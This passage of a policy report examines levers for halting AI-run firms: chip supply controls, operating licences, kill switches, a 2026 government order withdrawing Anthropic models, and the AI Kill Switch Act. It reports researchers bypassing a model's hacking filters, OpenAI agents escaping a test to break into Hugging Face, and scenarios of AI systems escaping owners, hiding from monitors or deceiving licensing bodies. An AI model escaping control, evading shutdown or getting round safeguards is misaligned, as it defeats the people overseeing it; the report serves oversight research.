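Several companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant and there are no local residents to object. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google plans to test its own chips on two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX, which merged with xAI soon afterwards, asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

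These plans are far from offering AI-run firms a refuge. The International Space Station's solar panels supply roughly 100 kW, so matching the 100 MW site would take about a thousand times as much power. Satellites in low orbit last only around five years, so a fleet would disappear unless someone kept launching replacements.

If the plans succeeded, no utility or zoning board would have power over the chips, but their owner would still be subject to the law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and a regulator can withdraw a radio licence or order the operator to shut down its satellites. The regulator would struggle to enforce that order if the operator refused, because it couldn't send a technician to disconnect the chips, and shooting down the satellites would fill the orbit with debris.

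### Refusing a site and closing one

Local governments in the United States decide what people may build on their land, mostly through zoning, which sets the permitted uses for each area. They have often used this power against data centres. DCD reported in September 2026 that the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, had voted to pause new applications. New York has a statewide moratorium that Jacobs describes as broader than the Texas pause. Techstrong.it reports that several local governments in Texas tried zoning changes or temporary bans, some of which faced legal challenges.

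The most sweeping proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and electricity costs. It would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 MW with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for builders to move abroad. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027.

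Even this bill wouldn't close any operating data centre. Its ban on upgrades would affect existing sites gradually, since their owners couldn't fit newer chips, but the installed machines could keep running. The bill would have been a strong measure against a production web in its early stages, but a weak one once the web had the buildings it needed.

Closing an existing site is legally much harder. When an American town changes its zoning, businesses that were already there can usually stay. If a government takes the property, or leaves it with no economic value, the Constitution requires it to pay compensation. Texas goes further and, since 2023, has required a city that ends a use its zoning used to allow to pay the business or give it time to recover its investment. Either could make it impossible for a city acting alone to close a data centre worth billions of dollars.

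Governments can close a lawful business that harms its neighbours, so the obstacle is mostly money and delay. Los Angeles once banned brickyards from a district where houses had grown up around one. The owner said the ban cut his land's value from about $800,000 to $60,000, but the Supreme Court upheld it without compensation in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915). Courts have become more protective of owners since then, so a state would have to show serious harm. It would be easier to show that a data centre's turbines pollute the air than that humans are gradually losing control of the firms inside.

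Private landlords have less power than governments. A landlord normally can't evict a tenant before the lease ends unless the tenant breaks its terms, and data-centre leases often run for 10 or 15 years. Until then, the owner controls only what the lease leaves open.

### China's Bitcoin miners

China's government has cut a whole computing industry, Bitcoin mining, off from electricity. Miners use specialised chips to compete at solving a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new coins. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China had about three-quarters of the world's mining power in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021.

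On 21 May 2021 a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Provinces with cheap electricity followed within weeks. On 18 June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 mining projects by the 20th. The total computing power used for Bitcoin mining worldwide fell by about half between the middle of May and the beginning of July, and Cambridge estimated China's share at zero for July and August.

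The state could do this because its power companies and local officials obeyed and few people depended on the mines. The mines were easy to find, since a large one draws as much power as a small town. Electricity did very well on four of the five questions, the exception being what keeps running afterwards.

Bitcoin kept running throughout. Its software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle roughly every two weeks to match the number of machines, and in early July it made the puzzle about 28% easier, the largest reduction until then. The remaining miners each earned more, which gave them a reason to expand. Many Chinese owners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States. The US share of mining power rose from 17% in April to 35% in August. Total mining power had recovered by about the end of the year, as one would expect from Critch's argument about replacement.

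Mining also reappeared inside China. Cambridge's estimate of the country's share rose from zero in August 2021 to 22% in September, which made it the second-largest producer again. The estimate relies on data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings and whose operators can see roughly where each machine connects from. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month, so the Cambridge researchers thought that many miners had probably never stopped, but had hidden their location behind foreign internet connections and later stopped hiding it. They suggested that underground miners were using off-grid electricity and spreading small operations over many places. Because miners could disguise where they were, both the zero and the 22% are uncertain. In late 2025, more than four years after the ban, the industry site Hashrate Index still put China's share at about 14%.

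An AI-run firm would be harder to hide than a cryptocurrency mine. A mining machine fits on a shelf, needs almost no bandwidth and loses little if its power fails. Chips training a large AI model have to exchange huge amounts of data, which until recently meant putting them in one building, and a firm that sells AI services has to connect to its customers. But inspectors' advantage is shrinking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that progress in distributed training could let many sites act as one data centre, and that inspectors may need to watch groups of as few as 5,000 chips. Such a group would draw about 7 to 10 MW, far below the 75 MW threshold for Texas's rules on large sites.

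Scher and Thiergart consider cheating by a determined government, and a company hiding from its own government would have fewer resources. Even so, they think covert data centres may be difficult to detect, and they prefer tracking chips, which come from a small number of factories, to searching for the buildings.

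## Chip supply and switches built into chips

Very few companies know how to make advanced AI chips, so the chips come from a small number of factories. If governments could stop those companies from selling to AI-run firms, they would cut off new computing power at every site, including sites with their own power plants and sites that nobody had found. But the chips the firms already had would keep running unless they had a built-in off switch.

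### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models. Rivals such as AMD and Google design their own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips. They also need stacks of very fast memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in large quantities. To print the finest patterns on silicon, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The machines cost around $200 million each, and ASML delivered 44 in 2024.

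A few governments, mainly those of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, could stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips. The United States has the most influence over this supply, because the factories depend on American tools and software, and American export law claims authority over foreign products made with them. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government won't license the sale.

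Governments could also put pressure on chip factories that already have their machines, because the machines need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. A bill before Congress in late 2026, the Match Act, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, an earlier draft would have banned the servicing outright.

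Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. Production takes place in a few dozen large, fragile factories, and rival states could use satellites or electricity use to check that a factory had closed. They write that, as a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium alone. They think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if it starts before the world has built enough chips to run such AI. It would also be hard to limit the moratorium to AI chips, since TSMC makes phone processors too and inspectors would have to check which designs went through each factory.

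### What keeps running when deliveries stop

A moratorium stops the flow of new chips and leaves the installed stock alone. If a fraction *d* of the stock fails or goes out of service each year, a stock that starts at *S*₀ shrinks after *t* years to

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(1 − *d*)ᵗ

At *d* = 10%, half the chips still work after about 6.6 years.

Some of the best data on chip failures comes from Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, Meta recorded 148 faulty chips and 72 faults in the chips' memory. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips per year. The real loss was probably lower, because a restart or repair often brings a chip back.

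Companies also retire chips that still work. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years, which would mean losing very roughly 17% of them a year. But owners mostly retire old chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so they would have less reason to retire them if nobody could buy new ones. In 2023, Microsoft's cloud business was still renting out Nvidia's K80, a chip from 2014.

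| Yearly loss | Basis | Time until half the chips are gone | Chips left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | About one in five of Meta's faults is beyond repair (an illustration) | 34 years | 90% |
| 9% | Every fault in Meta's run destroys a chip | 7.3 years | 62% |
| 10% | Round figure | 6.6 years | 59% |
| 17% | Owners retire chips on a six-year schedule | 3.8 years | 40% |

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but old chips tend to fail more often than new ones. Owners could compensate by running chips more gently and salvaging parts. By any of these figures, a firm with a large stock could keep running for years.

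The stock of chips could do more training even as it shrank. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that pace, a stock that lost 10% of its chips in a year could still do about two and a half times as much training. Progress would probably slow without new chips, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but it wouldn't stop. Barnett and colleagues therefore suggest restricting research on better algorithms as well.

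Delay matters more than the failure rate. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years, or slightly more than threefold a year. At that pace, a government that waited one year would face a stock three times as large. If the stock then shrank by 10% a year, it would take about 11 years to return to its size before the wait.

### Four years of controls on China

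The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best real-world test of withholding new chips, and the results are mixed.

China almost certainly has less computing power than it would have if it had been able to buy chips freely. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, although it covered only a small part of the world total and American companies would probably have led anyway. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Huawei has since planned large increases, but its suppliers lack extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so they have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment,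 which is slow and spoils more chips. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, but by the end of 2025 it hadn't produced a working chip.

Smugglers have filled part of the gap. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips had reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks that had each made deals of more than $100 million, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

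Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing any. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers part of this trade. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the operator of an overseas data centre may now need a licence before using chips it already has to start supplying a Chinese company with significant computing power. The rule therefore covers some chips that are already installed, but it works only if operators obey it. Regulators could write a similar rule against renting chips to AI-run firms, but they would need a way to recognise such firms, such as the registry that Arbel and colleagues propose.

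The controls have also changed with politics. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. It later agreed to sales of the stronger H200, with the United States taking 25% of the money, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China, but Eastland reports that it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. A government that takes a quarter of the money has a reason to permit more sales, and it would have the same reason if the buyers were AI-run firms.

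The record of chip smuggling into China probably understates what a general halt in chip production could do. Smugglers make money because companies elsewhere can buy the same chips lawfully. If every factory stopped, smugglers could only move chips that had already been made. China's government has also spent heavily on its own chip industry, on a scale no AI-run firm can match today. But an AI-run firm could be harder for American officials to locate than China, because it could buy chips through an ordinary company in any country that allowed the sale.

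### Finding and stopping the installed chips

Barnett and colleagues also list what authorities could do in an emergency about chips already in use, for example if an AI system escaped its owners and launched a cyberattack. The authorities would have to find the machines running the system, perhaps by tracing its internet addresses. To slow its spread, they could make cloud companies, banks and online job markets check their customers' identities.

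The paper describes shutting the system down as fairly easy technically if it runs only in data centres. If copies have spread to personal computers, finding them all may be impossible. The remaining options would include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and mass hacking. According to the paper, even these might not work.

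AI-run firms are closer to the easier case, since they would be harder to hide than Bitcoin miners. Barnett and colleagues judge that data-centre controls, including kill switches for the chips, face no technological obstacle. But somebody has to install these controls and keep access to them, and a firm that could keep inspectors out could keep them away from the switch. Controls built into the chips wouldn't require anyone to enter the building, but in 2025 the paper gave them its lowest rating, for technology that lacks even working prototypes.

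### A licence that runs out

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip has to renew regularly to keep working. Researchers have proposed several designs, which work roughly as follows.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores two numbers in the chip. One is a private key, a secret that belongs to that chip alone. The other is the licensing authority's public key, which lets the chip check the authority's signature but not forge it.
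2. When a licence is close to expiring, the chip produces a fresh random number, and its operator sends this to the authority with the chip's identity.
3. The authority signs a message that contains the identity, the random number and a limit, such as 30 days or a certain amount of computing.
4. The chip checks the signature and the random number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old licence.
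5. If the limit passes without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops.

A chip with an ordinary kill switch runs until it receives a command to stop, which an AI-run firm could block by unplugging a cable. This wouldn't help against a licence, since the chip would stop when the time ran out. Refusing to sign new licences would therefore deprive firms of installed chips, as refusing to sell deprives them of new ones, but within weeks instead of years.

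But the owner has the chip in its own building and could try to make it skip the check. The owner might load altered software, disturb the chip's power supply during the check, or cut the chip open to read its key. In 2018 hackers found a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Nvidia chip inside Nintendo's Switch game console. The flaw let people run software that Nintendo hadn't signed, and Nintendo couldn't repair the consoles it had already sold. A similar flaw in a licensed AI chip could let owners bypass the check on every chip of that model. An attack that required dismantling each chip would be much less useful to a firm with 50,000 of them.

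Scher and Thiergart describe a way to add such controls to existing chips. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. Firms would have to let technicians install it, though, so a rule for new chips would be easier to enforce. If computing power grew threefold a year, chips sold under such a rule would supply about two-thirds of the total after one year and 90% after two. Firms that feared a shutdown would try to buy the remaining unlicensed chips.

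### What Congress has considered

In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would have required regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence, Reuters reported. This would have come close to an operating licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster later cosponsored, covers tracking but not the startup restriction. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

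One way to track a chip is to measure how quickly it replies to a message from a server in a known place. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 km away, since the signal travels both ways. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up. He could make the chip look closer by copying its private key to a computer near the server, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the method can show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

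The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says prototypes already work on H100 chips.

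On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software sends data from the chips to Nvidia, and on the two newest generations it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). It only reads data, so it can't switch anything off. It covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of Nvidia's annual sales. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

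The Chip Security Act would go further by legally requiring checks on exported chips. But the version in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a proposed addition to the annual defence bill, explicitly does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or a lock that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't affect an AI-run firm in Texas.

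An audit of the building could satisfy the Chip Security Act's required check, without any check of the chip itself. Rehman (2026), a blogger who stresses that she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. A company that knew when the auditors were coming could move its chips first, which is why nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

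By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the final defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of a newer generation of Nvidia chips to China for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the bill becomes law, officials will have better records of where exported chips are, which they would need before they could stop the chips from running. The bill won't give them a way to do that, and neither will the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which would regulate AI developers, not chips.

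### Who should hold the keys

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an operating licence for a different purpose in January 2025. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous, to give people time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a secure chip that needed signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

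In Buterin's design, the same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one running without keeping all of them running. This would prevent the signers from using the system against a rival country or a company they dislike. It would also prevent them from stopping only the AI-run firms, because they would have to halt every large AI system in the world, including those that hospitals and human-run businesses use. That would make them very reluctant to do it.

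It is also hard to decide how many signatures to require. If all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop the chips, but a quarrel, bankruptcy or cyberattack that keeps one body from signing would stop them too. If two signatures are enough, the chips keep running when one body can't sign, but a firm that wanted to avoid a shutdown would need to win over or deceive only two bodies. A firm with a lot of money and a persuasive AI system might find that easier than breaking into the chips.

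Nvidia rejects built-in switches altogether. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that a switch is itself a vulnerability, because anyone who discovers how to use it can disable the machines that depend on the chip, such as CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

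Nvidia's example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993, with spare keys that would let officials read the messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze published its best-known flaw, which let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. So the Clipper Chip is better evidence that owners will get round a built-in control than that criminals will take it over, though either would be a serious problem.

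Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but its argument against a switch that works by command is strong, because a thief with the key could shut down a hospital's computers. A thief with the key to an operating licence could keep forbidden chips running but couldn't stop a chip before its licence expired. The greater danger with a licence is that the authority might be unable to sign renewals. A longer licence gives the authority more time to recover, but it also lets a firm keep running for longer after a refusal. Nvidia already accepts part of the risk of key theft, since its data-centre chips run only firmware signed by the company, and a thief with that signing key could also do great damage.

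A switch could also drive buyers away. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip, and that Nvidia denied there was one. A government that thinks Americans can turn off its computers has good reason to pay for its own chip factories. If enough governments did that, the United States and its allies would lose some of their control over chip supply.

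### When AI-run firms make the chips

In the failure stories, people can no longer use the chip supply to stop AI-run firms once automated factories make the chips, though no story describes the moment this happens. If a production web had to copy the whole supply chain, chips would probably be among the last things it stopped buying from humans. China has tried for years, with the resources of a large state, and still hasn't replaced ASML.

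But the web of AI-run firms wouldn't have to copy the supply chain if the existing chip companies joined. TSMC and ASML also face competitors and customers, and could hand more of their decisions to AI systems for the reasons Critch gives. An AI-run TSMC could supply other AI-run firms from its existing factories, and its human shareholders would still own it. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could still close the plants if they were willing and their police obeyed.

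Operating licences would remain useful for a while after that, because chips already in service would still need signatures. But an AI-run manufacturer could leave the signature check out of new chips, and inspectors would have to notice. Barnett and colleagues give their lowest readiness rating to verifying that new chips contain the required controls. Verification would be even harder if AI systems designed the chips and people no longer understood the designs, as happens with factories in Christiano's story. If the world's AI computing power tripled each year and all new chips lacked the check, those chips would supply two-thirds of it within a year.

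## Government orders to switch AI systems off

Chips that stop when a licence runs out are still only a proposal, so a government that wants to halt an AI system usually has to tell the company running it to switch it off. The US government did this in June 2026, when it wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models behind Luna's shop. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from all customers worldwide.

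### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has filters that send risky hacking requests to a weaker model.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials on Thursday evening about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of the filters. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called too. Officials spent hours on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 pm the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't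 describe. The models were still running when the deadline passed.

Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm the same day.

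The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

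### The government's reason and Anthropic's objections

The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a report in Dawn by Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access.

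Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the threat and that officials had described only a narrow weakness, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. The company argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

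Anthropic later reported that less capable models had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. The company had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was disproportionate, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government published no evidence of its own, so the public evidence favors Anthropic's position on this weakness.

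Officials may have had a reason to delay the release whatever Amazon found. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level should go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its own defences. But the government knew about the release beforehand and didn't object, according to a source close to Anthropic.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. American rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, points out that people who send questions to Fable never see its weights or code, and that the Commerce Department's own 2016 rule didn't count potential access alone as a release of technology. The notice also cited a regulation about military-intelligence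 users in a few countries, yet it covered foreigners from every country. The department could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its replies. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

Anthropic complied with the order before disputing it, even though the order may have been unlawful. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company had filed for a stock-market listing that an open conflict with the government could have jeopardized. A developer with less to lose might have kept its models running while it challenged the order in court.

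### The June order as a test of the lever

A single cabinet secretary could use this power. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't have to. He added that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate. OpenAI had already delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without an order.

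But the order depended on people at Anthropic to carry it out. Its chief executive spoke to officials that day, and its engineers cut off the models. In an economy of AI-run firms, the developer could itself be run by AI. Its software would then decide whether to comply with such an order, and its technicians might take their instructions from that software.

The government's June order was aimed at foreigners but affected everyone. An order against AI-run firms would be similarly hard to target. A developer sees accounts and payments, and it can't easily tell a warehouse that an AI system manages from one whose human manager uses AI all day. Without something like the registry that Arbel and colleagues propose, the developer would have to cut off both.

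The order did not cover Anthropic's other models, and rivals' models stayed on sale. To stop a group of AI-run firms this way, governments would have to get every developer with a capable enough model to switch it off at about the same time. One of the models that found the flaws in Amazon's report was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has no reason to obey a letter from the US government.

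The government order worked very quickly. It took five hours, while diesel can keep a data centre running for a day or two after it is disconnected from the grid.

It is harder to judge from this case how much disruption a shutdown would cause. Axios reported that the withdrawal jarred developers who had started using Fable and weakened the cyber defences of American allies. But the public had used Fable for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and substitutes were available. Withdrawing a model that had managed warehouses and power stations for years would be much more disruptive.

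### An order needs an addressee

A month after the June order, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, had to stop AI agents without knowing whose they were. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

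Until the agents' operator was identified, a government that wanted to order a shutdown would have had nobody to send the order to. Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing who ran them because it was defending its own computers, but only OpenAI could switch them off.

It would usually be easier to serve a shutdown order on an AI-run firm than to stop a model with published weights. Even a Delaware company without members has to name an agent to receive its legal papers, though that agent may be an office clerk with no access to the firm's software. But anyone who has downloaded a published model can run it, so an order to the original developer would not stop those copies.

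### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

On 23 July 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would give the government an explicit power to order shutdowns. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, covers a company only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
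- It offers the system to others, for instance through a website or a connection for software developers.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

The big AI developers meet these conditions. The kitchenware warehouse wouldn't be covered, although its AI supplier might be. A giant firm that trained its own model and used it only in its own business wouldn't be covered either, unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definitions, which the bill requires it to update every year.

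A covered company would have to be able to stop its system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The power to suspend one account would let the government act much more narrowly than it did in June, if it knew which account to name.

The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and a federal appeals court could review it later. This is much closer to the statutory process Anthropic asked for than the June letter was.

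The secretary could act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
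- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing.

Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the June order and the Hugging Face attack, but it fits neither well. Lutnick acted on the risk that foreign spies might use the models, whereas the bill requires an incident that has already happened. The July attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have claimed the bill's exemption for testing. The government could reply with good reason that the bill describes testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

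Critch's production web might never trigger the government's power to order AI systems switched off. Each firm in it could be pursuing the goal its owners gave it, with no system hiding anything or resisting a shutdown. The damage would come from the firms' combined activity, and officials would struggle to show that any one system had caused $100 million of it.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. For a company that barely met the revenue condition, 25 days at $20 million would equal a year's revenue from the system. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about 15% of its revenue if it refused for a year, and might accept that loss to keep its main product running. The department could also ask the Justice Department to sue, but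 the bill doesn't let officials take over a company that refuses.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. By early October it had one cosponsor, Moran, and had gone no further than a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before early January 2027.

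### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied how often anyone had stopped AI systems that caused harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He developed his method on 80 of these. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently sorted the other 1,400 using rules he had fixed beforehand, and he settled disagreements between them by a set procedure. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

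That left 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Government agencies stopped fewer than 5% of the systems, but a few of their orders were drastic. In 2019, American regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

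These figures don't show how likely a shutdown order is to work. In many incidents no one would have thought to order a halt. For example, a security robot knocked over a small child and kept going. The shopping centre withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as a case with no stop because the harm was already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, so a system that somebody quietly switched off in time is less likely to appear in it.

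His findings about why nobody stopped a system are more useful here but less reliable. He judged that in 632 of the 972 cases a stop had been possible but something was missing. In 506 of those cases it was legal authority, and in the other 126 it was technology that nobody had built. The legal count is higher partly because he treated deepfakes and similar fabricated content as a legal problem. Before he resolved their differences, the two models agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible.

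The pattern reversed for agents, which act over many steps with little supervision. Among 35 such cases, the missing element was technology in 30 and authority in five. This is very weak evidence that a new law would do little against AI-run firms, because 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

### Six places to halt an agent

Existing law barely covers who may stop a running AI system. Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including statutes, standards and company policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or be able to stop it. These seven come from the European Union, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only three of them concern a system in operation, while the others mostly suspend a service or restrict its use. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button on high-risk systems but gives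 no public authority the power to use it. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for halting one already in use.

These rules are also written as if there were one thing to switch off. An AI agent is a model connected to a program that passes on the model's instructions and uses its accounts and tools. The two often run on different companies' servers, and Perez identifies six places where somebody could interrupt them.

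| Place | Effect of stopping it | What can carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces nothing new | Instructions it has already given | The model's developer |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses that tool | The program can retry or find another route | The firm using the agent |
| The program's server | The program stops | Someone can restart it elsewhere | The firm or its cloud provider |
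| The model's servers | The model stops answering | The program, with requests already sent | The model's developer |
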